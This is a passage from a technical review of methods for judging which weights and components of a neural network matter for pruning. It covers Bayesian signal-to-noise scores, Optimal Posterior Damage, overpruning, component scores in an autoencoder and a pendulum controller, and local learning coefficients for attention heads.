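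It also fails when weights are correlated. In the regression, the full posterior ranks C and D last, but the diagonal approximation ignores the correlation between them and ranks them above A.

In the regression, variational inference with independent Gaussians gives the same answer as the diagonal approximation. Both ignore correlations, and both give C a variance of $0.25/n$, about a fiftieth of the true $12.56/n$. Kuhn and colleagues note that such methods are known to underestimate posterior variance. But in *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025) report that variational inference tends to overestimate the uncertainty of a network's predictions. They compared it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior without assuming a particular shape for it.

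Independent Gaussians can make each weight look far too certain and still overstate the variance of a prediction. If the inputs to C and D are both 2, the prediction depends on the sum of the two weights, which the data determine well. The full posterior gives the prediction a variance of about $1/n$. Independent Gaussians give $2/n$ because they ignore the fact that errors in C and D cancel.

In a real network the curvature also varies with the weights, so a learned spread reflects the average curvature over a region, while the Laplace spread reflects the curvature at one point. The learned spread may depend on the training run too. Kuhn and colleagues start every standard deviation at 1% of the scale they use for the initial weights, and a spread that training hasn't finished adjusting will still partly depend on that choice.

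Thiagarajan and colleagues use the learned spreads to estimate how much each weight contributes to the variance of the predictions. They then sample the influential weights accurately and fix the rest at their means instead of deleting them. A weight can be unimportant by this measure because the data determine it precisely, even if setting it to zero would ruin the output.

### Marginal likelihood training and Optimal Posterior Damage

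Researchers had used automatic relevance determination mainly in linear models. Dhahri, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor*, applied it to deep networks to make them easier to prune. Their method, SpaM, trains the weights as usual for a while and then alternates between updating the weights and updating the prior precisions. For the second step it uses the Laplace approximation to the marginal likelihood:

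$$\log p(\text{data}\mid\delta) \approx \log p(\text{data}, w^*\mid\delta) - \tfrac12\log\left|\tfrac{1}{2\pi}P\right|$$

Here $w^*$ is the current set of weights and $P$ is the posterior precision matrix, which is the curvature of the summed loss plus the prior precisions. The first term favours weights that fit the data and are probable under the prior. The second term penalises solutions that depend on finely tuned weights. The prior precision can be the same for the whole network or differ by layer, unit or weight.

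The matrix $P$ also supplies a pruning score almost for free. Dhahri and colleagues call it Optimal Posterior Damage:

$$S_i = P_{ii}\,w_i^2$$

With a diagonal Laplace approximation, this score is the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so the two give the same ranking. It differs from the saliency in *Optimal Brain Damage* by a constant factor and because it includes the prior.

Including the prior gives a better estimate of how much deleting a weight raises the data loss. Training stops where the prior's pull towards zero balances the slope of the data loss, so that slope is $-\delta_iw_i$ instead of zero. If the loss is quadratic, deleting the weight raises the summed data loss by $\tfrac12nF_{ii}w_i^2+\delta_iw_i^2$. The older saliency includes only the first term. Half of $S_i$ includes the first term and half of the second, so it is closer to the actual increase but still too low.

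Dhahri and colleagues pruned a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and did not retrain it afterwards. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, and "ordinary" means training with a conventional prior, equivalent to weight decay. SNIP scores weights by a first-order measure, and GraSP uses second derivatives to preserve gradient flow through the network.

| Score | Training | 80% removed | 90% | 95% | 99% |
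|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Posterior Damage | Ordinary | 88.1 | 64.1 | 37.5 | 17.3 |
| Optimal Posterior Damage | SpaM | 90.8 | 90.7 | 90.0 | 66.3 |
| Magnitude | Ordinary | 88.2 | 61.6 | 32.9 | 16.1 |
| Magnitude | SpaM | 91.6 | 89.2 | 81.8 | 41.8 |
| GraSP | Ordinary | 82.9 | 48.7 | 26.5 | 15.8 |
| GraSP | SpaM | 91.5 | 89.4 | 82.2 | 41.5 |
| SNIP | Ordinary | 54.0 | 26.7 | 13.9 | 12.6 |
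| SNIP | SpaM | 67.4 | 33.8 | 17.1 | 11.9 |

The training method affects accuracy much more than the score does. With 95% of the weights removed, training with SpaM raises the accuracy of magnitude pruning by 49 points, and changing the score from magnitude to Optimal Posterior Damage adds another 8. With 80% removed, magnitude is slightly more accurate than Optimal Posterior Damage. SNIP probably does badly because it relies on gradients, which are small in a trained network.

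Most of the benefit of marginal likelihood training seems to come from giving each weight its own prior. Dhahri and colleagues trained LeNet, a small image network, on MNIST and then removed 95% of its weights. With Optimal Posterior Damage, accuracy was 98.7% with a separate prior for each weight, 94.7% with one for each layer and 74.8% with one for the whole network. Ordinary training gave 92.8%, which is better than marginal likelihood training with a single shared prior.

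They also tested fully connected networks, a Wide ResNet, an MLP-Mixer (an image network without attention or convolutions), a small vision transformer and GPT-2. On MNIST, the vision transformer trained with SpaM kept 97% accuracy with 95% of its weights removed, whether they ranked weights by Optimal Posterior Damage or by magnitude. After ordinary training, its accuracy fell below 20% with either score. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, limiting SpaM to two steps to save computation. With 60% of the weights removed, accuracy was significantly higher with Optimal Posterior Damage than with the other scores, where it fell toward the 50% expected from guessing.

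Adding up $S_i$ over a convolutional filter or a unit gives a score for the whole component. Using these scores to remove components from LeNet cut computation and memory by a factor of 10 to 20, with little loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing. The main experiments don't show how much the prior term contributes, because they don't compare the score with *Optimal Brain Damage*.

*SoU-RHS* (2026) extends the group approach for image networks by placing a horseshoe prior on each filter. This prior has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so it shrinks poorly supported filters strongly and the others only a little. An extra term keeps the largest filters from growing without limit.

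### Overpruning

A network that is easy to prune may have lost useful parts during training. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units to predict Boston house prices, modeling the weights as independent Gaussians with learned spreads. Training switched off 39 of the units. Their output weights were close to zero with little uncertainty, and their incoming weights had returned to the prior. As this happened, the fit got worse on both the training and test data, which is a sign of underfitting.

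The complexity cost causes this. Suppose a unit has 13 inputs, as in the Boston data, and every weight has a standard normal prior. If its 13 incoming weights and one output weight each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, each adds 2.3 to the cost, for a total of 32. If the output weight is instead fixed near zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, it adds 4.1. The incoming weights then no longer affect the output, so they can return to the prior and add nothing. Switching the unit off lowers the total loss unless the unit improves the log-probability of the data by more than 28.

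To rule out a poor training run as the reason units were switched off, Trippe and Turner generated data from a network with 50 units and started the approximation at the true weights with very small spreads. Training still switched off many units, though fewer with more data. With only a few data points, an exact posterior would be very wide for most output weights, whereas the approximation was concentrated tightly around zero.

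*Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) proves that as the number of hidden units grows without limit, the complexity penalty pulls every output weight towards zero, and the approximation ends up far from the true posterior.

Trippe and Turner suspect that overpruning explains why Blundell and colleagues could delete 98% of their weights. The MNIST results give this some support. With a single Gaussian prior, test error rose from 1.82% to 2.04% as the hidden layers grew from 400 to 1,200 units, as overpruning would predict. But with the mixed prior, which the pruning test used, error fell slightly from 1.36% to 1.32%. That is about as good as dropout, a standard way to prevent overfitting, so this network showed no obvious underfitting. Trippe and Turner reply that DropConnect, which amounts to a more restricted approximation, did better still, with an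 error of 1.2%. However, that figure came from an ensemble of five networks.

One remedy is to fix the spreads instead of learning them, which removes the low-penalty way to switch off a unit. In Trippe and Turner's tests on six small datasets, this gave the most consistently good predictions among the variational methods. Fixing the spreads also makes the signal-to-noise ratio useless as a separate score, because with equal spreads the ratio ranks weights by the size of the mean. Kuhn and colleagues kept the learned spreads and multiplied the complexity penalty by 0.1 to prevent a similar collapse.

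SpaM is less prone to the problem because its Laplace approximation doesn't add noise to the weights during training. Its networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones before pruning. Its estimate of a weight's importance can still be wrong, because the approximation describes the loss only around one solution. Sampling weights around a trained model only partly overcomes this limitation.

Even with overpruning, the score is still correct for someone who only wants a smaller network, because the units are idle and deleting them does no harm. Overpruning does its damage during training. It matters more if someone reads a low score as evidence that the task doesn't need the unit, because a different approximation to the same posterior might have used it.

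### Whether the spread adds anything to the mean

Results conflict on whether ranking weights by signal-to-noise ratio works better than ranking them by magnitude. *Bootstrap Your Own Variance* (2023) found that it did in a network trained without labels, when each layer was pruned separately and the network was not retrained. Kuhn and colleagues found little difference, but they retrained after each round of pruning. They trained Bayesian versions of three image networks on CIFAR-10, then repeatedly deleted the lowest-scoring 20% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained again. After 20 rounds, about 1.2% of the weights were left.

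One of the three was ViT-tiny, a small vision transformer, which provides the most informative test from 2025 or 2026 of a Bayesian score on a transformer. Its accuracy rose as Kuhn and colleagues removed the first half of the weights and began to decline only after they had removed 90%. The Bayesian versions also beat an ordinary network pruned by magnitude. But on all three networks, ranking weights by the mean alone, $|\mu_i|$, worked about as well as ranking them by the signal-to-noise ratio. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that pruning should depend mainly on the mean and only secondarily on the spread. Their error bars come from repeated draws of the weights, not repeated training, so small differences between the scores could be chance.

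A third score, $\sqrt{\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2}$, did much worse on the transformer, where accuracy fell steadily from the start. Pruning by this score keeps weights with a large spread, while pruning by the signal-to-noise ratio removes them. Keeping them should hurt accuracy, because the formula for the net change in loss subtracts $\sigma_i^2$ from $\mu_i^2$ instead of adding it.

Others have nevertheless argued for protecting such weights. *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks* (2015) proposed a score called signal-plus-robustness, reasoning that training with random noise makes useful weights tolerant of changes in scale, and found that it worked better than signal-to-noise. *Compact Bayesian Neural Networks via pruned MCMC sampling* (2025) uses a similar rule alongside the usual one, estimating the spreads from posterior samples. The 2015 tests used networks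 trained with noise that multiplies the weights, which may be why a large spread meant something different there.

Some work on language models ranks weights by posterior variance alone, without using the mean. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) fine-tunes a model through adapters, small added matrices that change its behaviour while the original weights stay fixed, and then deletes the 10% of adapter weights with the largest variance. If every weight has the same prior, a diagonal Laplace approximation would make this equivalent to deleting the weights with the least Fisher information, the score that performed so poorly in Berman and colleagues' tests, though deleting only 10% limits the possible harm.

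In *Push Puppet Networks*, Kubinec (2026) adds a small number of gates to a language model and learns, under a hierarchical Bayesian penalty, which layers to keep at each target size, rather than scoring weights after training. A user can then load a model of the chosen size without further computation. The method compares favourably with Wanda and with SparseGPT, another standard method for pruning language models, when less than half of the network's structure remains. Because the method removes whole structures, the pruned model also runs measurably faster on ordinary graphics processors. The comparison tests the gates and the extra training together, so it provides little evidence about whether posterior uncertainty is a good guide to which weights matter.

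## An autoencoder and a pendulum controller: three scores tracked during training

Most results so far compare one or two kinds of score on a given network. Sundaram, Ulmen and Görges (2026), in *Component-Aware Pruning Framework for Neural Network Controllers via Gradient-Based Importance Estimation*, computed a gradient, a Fisher and a Bayesian score for the same components throughout training. They wanted to find which parts of a neural network controller they could shrink to run it on small hardware. They also used the scores to examine three common assumptions: that connections between modules matter most, that early layers matter more than later ones, and that importance stays fixed during training.

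### The two networks and their groups

The first network is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each MNIST digit into a short list of numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the image from that list. The length of the list, called the latent size, was 8, 64, 256 or 512. The loss is the mean squared error of the reconstruction.

The second is TD-MPC, a controller that Hansen, Wang and Su (2022) introduced in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*. Here it swings up a pole and balances it, using only camera images. An encoder turns the images into 50 numbers, the latent state $z$. A dynamics model predicts how $z$ changes after an action $a$, a reward model $R$ predicts the reward for each step, and two value networks $Q$ predict the reward still to come. A policy network suggests actions. The controller compares hundreds of five-step action sequences by their estimated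 total reward:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{4}\gamma^t R(z_t,a_t)+\gamma^5 Q(z_5,a_5)$$

Here $\gamma = 0.99$ gives later rewards slightly less weight. The controller carries out the first action of its plan and then plans again.

The components come from the method in *Enhanced Pruning Strategy for Multi-Component Neural Architectures Using Component-Aware Graph Analysis* (Sundaram, Ulmen and Görges, 2025). Deleting a unit forces matching deletions in the layers connected to it, so pruning software collects those layers into a group. In a network with several modules, these groups can become very large. The 2025 method traces each module separately and puts the connections between modules in separate groups. With ordinary groups, the controller lost half its total reward when pruning removed 40% of its weights. With the smaller groups, the reward declined more gradually.

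| Network | Group | Weights | Layer that fits this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Encoder 1 | 202,148 | 520 units to 388 |
| | Encoder 2 | 339,560 | 652 units to 520 |
| | Decoder 1 | 339,692 | 520 units to 652 |
| | Decoder 2 | 202,280 | 388 units to 520 |
| | Encoder-decoder link | 99,584 | 388 units to 256 |
| Controller | Encoder 1 | 25,632 | 5×5 convolution |
| | Encoder 2 and 3 | 9,248 each | 3×3 convolutions |
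| | Dynamics, reward, policy, two value networks | 262,656 each | 512 units to 512 |
| | Encoder-policy link | 26,112 | 50 units to 512 |
| | Link to dynamics, reward and value networks | 369,152 | several layers |

The last column follows from arithmetic. A fully connected layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs has $n(m+1)$ parameters, including one offset per output, so a layer with 652 inputs and 520 outputs has $520\times 653 = 339{,}560$. The autoencoder's layer sizes fit a network that narrows in equal steps from 784 pixels through 652, 520 and 388 units to 256, then widens in the same way. With two normalisation parameters for each hidden unit, such a network has exactly the 2,312,992 parameters that Sundaram and colleagues report.

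If this reconstruction is right, none of the five groups includes the layer that takes the pixels as input, which would have 511,820 parameters, more than any group. The controller's first layer seems to be missing too, because Hansen and colleagues' image encoder starts with a 7×7 convolution and no group is the right size for it. The scores therefore can't show whether the first layers matter most. The controller's groups also overlap, since their sizes add up to 1,752,672 parameters and the whole controller has only 1,548,360.

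### Three scores from one gradient

For each batch of examples, training computes the slope $g_i$ of the batch's loss for every weight. In a group of $N$ weights, the gradient score $G$ and the Fisher score $F$ are

$$G = \frac1N\sum_i |g_i| \qquad\qquad F = \frac1N\sum_i g_i^2$$

The Fisher score squares the slopes after combining the whole batch, as popular EWC libraries do. On a single batch, this ties it closely to the gradient score:

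$$F = G^2 + \text{the variance of } |g_i| \text{ within the group}$$

The two scores can rank groups differently on that batch only if slopes are more uneven in some groups than in others. Suppose every weight in one group has a slope of 0.01, which gives $G = 0.01$ and $F = 0.0001$. In another group, 5% of the weights have a slope of 0.1 and the rest have a slope of 0, which gives $G = 0.005$ and $F = 0.0005$. The first group ranks higher on the gradient score, but the second ranks higher on the Fisher score. When the two scores agree, the Fisher score adds little independent evidence.

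The Bayesian score is meant to add a memory of how active each group has been since training began. It treats $G$ on each batch as a draw from an exponential distribution with an unknown rate, and it describes that rate by a Gamma distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. After each batch, the parameters and the score are

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha+\kappa,\qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta+\kappa\,\frac{G}{\eta},\qquad \mu=\frac{\alpha}{\beta},\qquad \text{score}=\log(1+\mu)\,(1+F)$$

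The constant $\kappa = 0.25$ makes each batch count as a quarter of an observation, and $\eta$ sets the scale. The posterior here describes the activity of a group's gradients, whereas signal-to-noise ratios come from a posterior over the weights, so the two kinds of Bayesian score have little in common.

All three scores then go through the same smoothing. By default, each new smoothed score is nine-tenths of the old one plus one-tenth of the latest raw score, so the latest 22 batches contribute more than 90% of the total weight. Smoothing also adds a second source of disagreement between $G$ and $F$, because a few batches with unusually large slopes raise an average of squares more than an average of absolute values.

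### The cycling weight penalty

Gradients become small late in training, which can make the scores hard to tell apart. To keep them apart, Sundaram and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the weights that rises and falls:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_g \frac{S_g(t)}{\sqrt{N_g}}\sum_{i\in g}|w_i|$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of weights in group $g$. The penalty strength $S_g$ follows a cosine curve between 0.000001 and 0.00002 every 20 epochs (passes through the data), peaking at a different time for each group. The paper also proposes treating groups as critical if their weights stay large when the penalty is strong, but its results use only the three scores.

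The slopes probably include this penalty, although the score formulas don't show whether they do, because a cycling penalty can disturb the slopes directly only if it is part of the loss being differentiated. If so, the penalty adds a term of size $\lambda S_g/\sqrt{N_g}$ to the slope for every nonzero weight. For the same $S_g$, that term is 5.3 times as large in a group of 9,248 weights as in a group of 262,656.

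Leaving the penalty out of the scored loss wouldn't fully remove its influence because, as with a prior, training under a fixed penalty settles where the average slope of the task loss is as large as the slope of the penalty. The size of the effect depends on $\lambda$, which the paper doesn't specify. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty contributes at most about 0.0000002 per weight in the groups of 9,248, which is probably small compared with the noise from using batches.

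### The reported rankings

In the autoencoder, the link between encoder and decoder ranks first on all three scores at latent sizes 8 and 64, but at 512 it falls behind other groups, especially the decoder layers. Sundaram and colleagues explain this change by the link's width. When only 8 numbers carry the whole image, damage to the link loses information that nothing else can supply, but a wide link has spare capacity. The first encoder group ranks lowest at every latent size.

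They attribute the low rank of the first encoder group to redundancy in a large initial layer, but the group sizes suggest that the initial layer isn't in any of the groups.

In the controller, encoder groups 2 and 3 have the highest gradient and Fisher scores, followed by encoder group 1 and the dynamics model. The links, policy and value networks come next, and the reward model is last. This goes against the idea that links always matter most. It only partly supports the idea about early layers, because the encoder ranks highest overall but its later groups outrank its first.

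### Small groups and averages

All three scores average over a group's weights, which favours small groups. Suppose a unit has one incoming weight and one outgoing weight of $v$. Replacing it with two copies, each with an outgoing weight of $v/2$, leaves the network's output unchanged. But each incoming weight now has half the original slope, so $G$ for the incoming weights halves and $F$ falls to a quarter, even though removing all the incoming weights would do as much harm as before.

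An average per weight is still useful for compression, since someone who wants to save memory needs to know how much performance drops for each weight deleted. It is less suitable for judging how much a network relies on a whole component, which is what the claims about links and encoders concern.

The autoencoder's link grows with the latent size. If the layer before it keeps its 388 units, the link has 3,112 weights at latent size 8, 24,896 at 64 and 199,168 at 512. Encoder 1 and Decoder 2 are each about 65 times as large as the link at latent size 8, but about the same size as the link at 512. The link therefore loses its lead as the advantage of being small disappears. The narrowness explanation may still be right, because a narrow link has both fewer weights and more information passing through each one. These two effects can't be separated using the averages alone.

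The same problem affects the controller. The reward group has 28.4 times as many weights as encoder group 2 or 3. If the scores were sums, either encoder group would still rank above the reward group only if its average were more than 28.4 times the reward group's, and the reported order doesn't show whether it is.

Convolutions reuse each weight at many places in an image, and a weight's slope adds up its effects at all of them, which could also raise the encoder's scores. With the 84×84 images that Hansen and colleagues used, the 5×5 layer applies each weight at 324 positions, and the two 3×3 layers apply theirs at 64 and 9. The paper lists 28×28 images, but the controller's total parameter count fits the larger size. Reuse can't be the whole explanation, because encoder group 1 reuses its weights most and still ranks below the other two.

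Summing also wouldn't stop the scores from depending on each layer's arbitrary scale, because they ignore weight size. Normalised layers are especially easy to rescale, since shrinking all their incoming weights barely changes the output but increases the gradients proportionally.

### Different losses within the controller

All the groups in the autoencoder learn from the same reconstruction error, but the controller's groups don't all learn from the same loss. The reward model learns only from errors in predicted reward, which Hansen and colleagues multiply by 0.5. The value networks learn from errors in predicted value, multiplied by 0.1. The dynamics model and the encoder learn from both of these errors and from errors in predicting the next latent state, which are multiplied by 2. The policy has a separate objective.

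These multipliers affect the ranking. If the errors stayed the same, raising the multiplier for reward errors from 0.5 to 2 would make the reward group's gradient score 4 times as large and its Fisher score 16 times as large. It would barely change how the reward model learns, because Adam largely cancels changes in the scale of the gradients.

Accurate predictions also lower the scores. For a squared error, the slope is proportional to the error times the prediction's sensitivity to the weight. True Fisher information depends only on that sensitivity if the noise is assumed to have a fixed size. If the typical error in predicted reward fell from 0.1 to 0.01, $F$ would fall to about a hundredth of its value, even though a given change in the weights would shift the predictions as much as before. The reward model may therefore come last partly because rewards are easy to predict in this task.

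The reward model would still be necessary, because the planner uses it at each of the five steps of every action sequence it considers. Setting the model's output to zero would leave the planner with only the value estimate at the end of the sequence.

### The Bayesian formula as printed

According to Sundaram and colleagues, the Bayesian score ranks groups with large, persistent gradients highly. The printed formula does the opposite in nearly all realistic cases. $\mu$ estimates the rate of an exponential distribution, which is one divided by the mean, so larger gradients give a lower $\mu$.

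Suppose two groups have average activities $G$ of 0.01 and 0.001, $\eta$ is 1, and the prior is ignored. After many batches, $\mu$ is 100 for the first group and 1,000 for the second. If $F$ is negligible, their scores are $\log 101 = 4.6$ and $\log 1001 = 6.9$, so the less active group ranks higher. With a prior of $\alpha=\beta=1$ for both groups, the scores after 1,000 batches are 4.3 and 5.3, which are lower but in the same order.

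The factor $1+F$ could reverse the order only in extreme cases. The first group would need an $F$ of about 0.5, but if every slope were 0.01, $F$ would be only 0.0001. For $F$ to reach 0.5 with the same average slope, one weight in 5,000 would need a slope of 50 and the rest slopes of zero.

The printed formula is also hard to reconcile with the reported rankings. Under this formula, the group with the largest gradients should usually have the lowest Bayesian score. In the autoencoder, however, the link ranks first on all three scores at two latent sizes, and the first encoder group trails at all four sizes. A group could rank first on both the gradient and Bayesian scores if its gradients were small for most of training and then became large, because the Bayesian score depends on the whole of training while the gradient score reflects recent batches. But it is unlikely that this happened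 to the link at both sizes and that the reverse happened to the first encoder group at all four.

A more likely explanation is that the rankings came from code that differs from the formula. For example, if the code swapped the two updates, so that activity adds to $\alpha$ and the number of batches adds to $\beta$, $\mu$ would be the average activity. The two groups would then score about 0.010 and 0.001, in the order the paper describes. There seems to be no public code or corrected version, so this is a guess. If it is correct, the Bayesian score is mostly a long-run average of the gradient score, and its agreement with the other two isn't independent support for the ranking.

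The choice of formula also changes the meaning of one result for the controller. The reward model's Bayesian score falls steadily during training, which Sundaram and colleagues interpret as a loss of importance. If the formula uses the average activity, the fall means the reward model's gradients have been shrinking, but under the printed formula it means their long-run average has been growing.

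### Rankings that change during training

Over 200 epochs of training at latent size 512, the autoencoder's link starts with a high score, but the decoder layers gradually overtake it. The crossings are clearest in the gradient and Fisher scores. The Bayesian score should change more slowly whichever formula the code used, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ accumulate over all batches without discounting old ones. After 10,000 batches, one more batch shifts the average activity by only about a ten-thousandth of the difference between the new value and the old average. In the controller, the order of the main groups settles early in training, but the scores continue to drift.

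Sundaram and colleagues interpret the crossings as a shift in what the network depends on, from connecting its parts early in training to refining the image later. But a group's gradients also depend on how much its weights still have to change, which can make the scores misleading, as the four-weight regression shows. All four weights start at zero and are trained on the full data with a step size of 0.01, and the gradient score is measured on batches of 1,000. At the start, the scores are about 10 for A, 8 for C and D, and 3 for B. After 30 steps, B has the highest score at 2.2, and the rest are below 0.7. At the end, A is highest again at 0.25, followed by C and D at 0.05 and B at 0.025.

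B goes from last to first and back to last because it learns slowly. Removing B degrades the finished model more than removing any other weight, yet pruning by either the early or the final ranking would have removed it. The crossings in the autoencoder may also reflect the order in which its layers learn.

The cycling penalty could also create crossings, because its strength varies by a factor of 20 and peaks at different times for different groups. But those crossings should reverse within each 20-epoch cycle, whereas the reported shift from the link to the decoder is gradual.

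The paper proposes pruning during training as one use of its method, but changing scores make this harder. At latent size 512, pruning based on an early ranking would favor keeping the link over decoder layers that later score higher. The paper leaves the effect of such early pruning to future work.

### Evidence from pruning the same networks

Sundaram and colleagues did not use any of their rankings to prune either network. Removing whole groups from the autoencoder would have revealed little about the rankings, because all five groups appear to lie on the only path from the pixels to the reconstruction. Removing any one of them would make the decoder produce the same image for every input. A more informative test would remove either the same share of units or the same number of weights from each group, one group at a time. The choice between these matters in the controller, where 20% of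 the reward group is about 52,500 weights and 20% of encoder group 2 is about 1,850.

Two earlier papers did prune what appear to be the same networks, choosing how much to remove by trial instead of by importance scores. In *Application-Specific Component-Aware Structured Pruning of Deep Neural Networks in Control*, Sundaram, Ulmen and colleagues (2025) searched for the best fraction to remove from each group at a target of 20% for the whole network. In the autoencoder with latent size 256, the search removed the smallest fraction from the link (49.5%) and the largest from Decoder 1 (65.5%), although the 2026 scores often rate the first decoder group among the more sensitive.

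The quality figures for that pruned autoencoder conflict. Its mean squared error rose from 0.0022 to 0.0085, but its peak signal-to-noise ratio, which should fall as the error rises, also rose, from 22.3 to 25.3 decibels. The search is therefore weak evidence about the autoencoder either way.

For the controller, the same search removed 5% to 6% of each encoder group, 20% to 24% of each group of 262,656 weights and nothing from the links. The pruned controller earned a total reward of 720 per episode, compared with 605 after magnitude pruning at the same target and 859 for the intact controller. The light pruning of the encoder partly reflects its size, because deleting all of encoder group 2 would remove only 0.6% of the network and barely help meet the target. The larger link has more weights than any other group and lost none, so size can't explain why it was left intact. The links are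 only in the middle of the 2026 rankings.

In *COM-PACT*, Sundaram, Ulmen and colleagues (2025) looked for the point at which pruning makes the controller unstable. They trained a second network to compute a Lyapunov function, a quantity that should fall steadily to zero as a stable controller brings the pole upright. They then searched for pruning fractions that kept this quantity falling steadily, and chose not to prune the links. The table shows four of the resulting controllers.

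| Whole network removed | Encoder groups 1, 2, 3 | Dynamics | Reward model | Policy | Total reward | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 19.0% | 19.6% | 851 | Yes |
| 20.1% | 0%, 11.5%, 11.4% | 38.6% | 45.3% | 10.6% | 794 | Yes |
| 24.4% | 12.4%, 0%, 11.3% | 58.4% | 46.5% | 10.4% | 689 | Borderline |
| 34.4% | 11.4%, 11.6%, 0% | 72.6% | 70.8% | 27.6% | 602 | No |

The first row fits the 2026 ranking fairly well. When the search had to remove only a tenth of the network, it took weights from the reward model, policy and value networks and none from the encoder or dynamics model. The reward model could lose 45% of its group while the controller stayed stable. But the dynamics group lost almost as much in the same controller, even though it ranks well above the reward model on the gradient and Fisher scores. Between the second and third rows, the share removed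 from the reward model hardly changes, while the share removed from the dynamics model rises by 20 percentage points and the controller becomes borderline. This suggests that the dynamics model is the more sensitive of the two, although encoder group 1 also lost weights in that step.

*COM-PACT* also reports two tests that targeted particular modules. The controller became unstable with less than 8% of the whole network removed when pruning targeted the encoder, and with 15% removed when it targeted the dynamics model. The share of each module removed could be much higher. The three encoder groups make up only 2.9% of the network, so removing all of them would still stay under 8%. If the whole 15% came from the dynamics group, that group lost 88% of its weights. Losses this large would probably damage many components, and neither test removed a comparable share of the reward model alone.

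## Attention heads in a small language model: posterior sampling against curvature and removal

In a direction with no curvature, the Laplace approximation can't be used to estimate how far the weights could move before the loss rises. Another approach is to sample weights around the trained ones and measure the average rise in loss. Researchers have done this for each attention head of a small language model and compared the results with curvature and ablation.

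### Minima without curvature

Two losses that depend on a single weight, $w^2$ and $w^4$, both have their minimum at zero, and moving the weight from 0 to 1 raises either loss by 1. But the second derivative at the minimum is 2 for $w^2$ and 0 for $w^4$, so a curvature score is zero for $w^4$, just as it would be for a completely flat loss.

Diagonal Hessian saliency can mislead pruning. Suppose the trained weight is 1 and the loss is either $(w-1)^2$ or $(w-1)^4$. Setting the weight to 0 raises the loss by 1 in both cases, but the saliency score predicts an increase of 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

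According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), most machine learning models have some weight settings at which the Fisher information matrix is singular, meaning that the weights can move in some direction without changing the predictions to first order. These settings are a vanishingly small share of all possible settings, but the shape of the loss around them determines how the model learns as the amount of data grows.

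The local learning coefficient, which the same paper introduced, describes this shape through the volume of nearby weights with low loss. For $w^2$, the loss is below $\epsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\epsilon^{1/2}$, a range of width $2\epsilon^{1/2}$. For $w^4$ the width is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, the widths are 0.02 and 0.2. In general, as *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets out, the volume for small $\epsilon$ is

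$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, so it is 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$. A lower coefficient means more freedom to vary the weights.

The coefficient $\lambda$ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the minimum, because halving the allowed loss shrinks the volume by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) supports this reading by proving that the coefficient appears in the excess length of a particular code that uses a neural network to describe data.

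The steepness of the loss doesn't affect the coefficient. For $100w^2$ the low-loss range is a tenth as wide as for $w^2$, but it shrinks at the same rate, so the coefficient is still 1/2. Each of the four weights in the regression therefore has a coefficient of 1/2, and the score doesn't distinguish them. The whole model has a coefficient of 2. If C and D had identical inputs, the loss would depend only on their sum, and the pair would have a coefficient of 1/2 instead of 1. Each weight would still have a coefficient of 1/2 with the other held fixed, so the components' coefficients don't always add up to that of the whole.

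*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact values for a small network that represents six features in two dimensions. A solution that represents five of the features has a coefficient of 7 and a loss of 0.069, while one that represents all six has a coefficient of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The second solution fixes three more parameters than the first, and its coefficient is higher by half that number, 1.5.

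### Estimating the coefficient of one head

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a language model. The usual estimate comes from the average loss of weights sampled near the trained weights $w^*$:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L(w)]-L(w^*)\right), \qquad p(w)\propto \exp\left(-n\beta L(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right)$$

The number $n\beta$ sets how strongly the samples favour low loss, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly they stay near $w^*$. Without the $\gamma$ term, the average loss is $1/(2n\beta)$ for $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ for $w^4$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives the correct coefficients of 1/2 and 1/4.

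To draw the samples, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. With step size $\eta$ and a fresh draw $z$ from a standard normal distribution, each step is

$$w \leftarrow w-\frac{\eta}{2}\left(n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w)+\gamma(w-w^*)\right)+\sqrt{\eta}\,z$$

where $L_m$ is the loss on a small batch. To score one attention head, they apply this update only to the head's weights and hold all the others at their trained values.

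Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) introduced this restriction to single components in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They used $n\beta=30$, $\gamma=200$ and a step size of 0.001, with four runs of 200 samples.

At these settings the estimate can be far from the coefficient. In a direction with constant curvature $h$, it comes to

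$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

This is half the share of the precision that comes from the data, as MacKay defines it, with $\gamma$ as the prior precision. It is close to 1/2 only if the curvature is much larger than $200/30$, about 6.7. The estimate is 0.12 instead of 0.5 for $w^2$, where the curvature is 2, and 0.002 instead of 0.25 for $w^4$.

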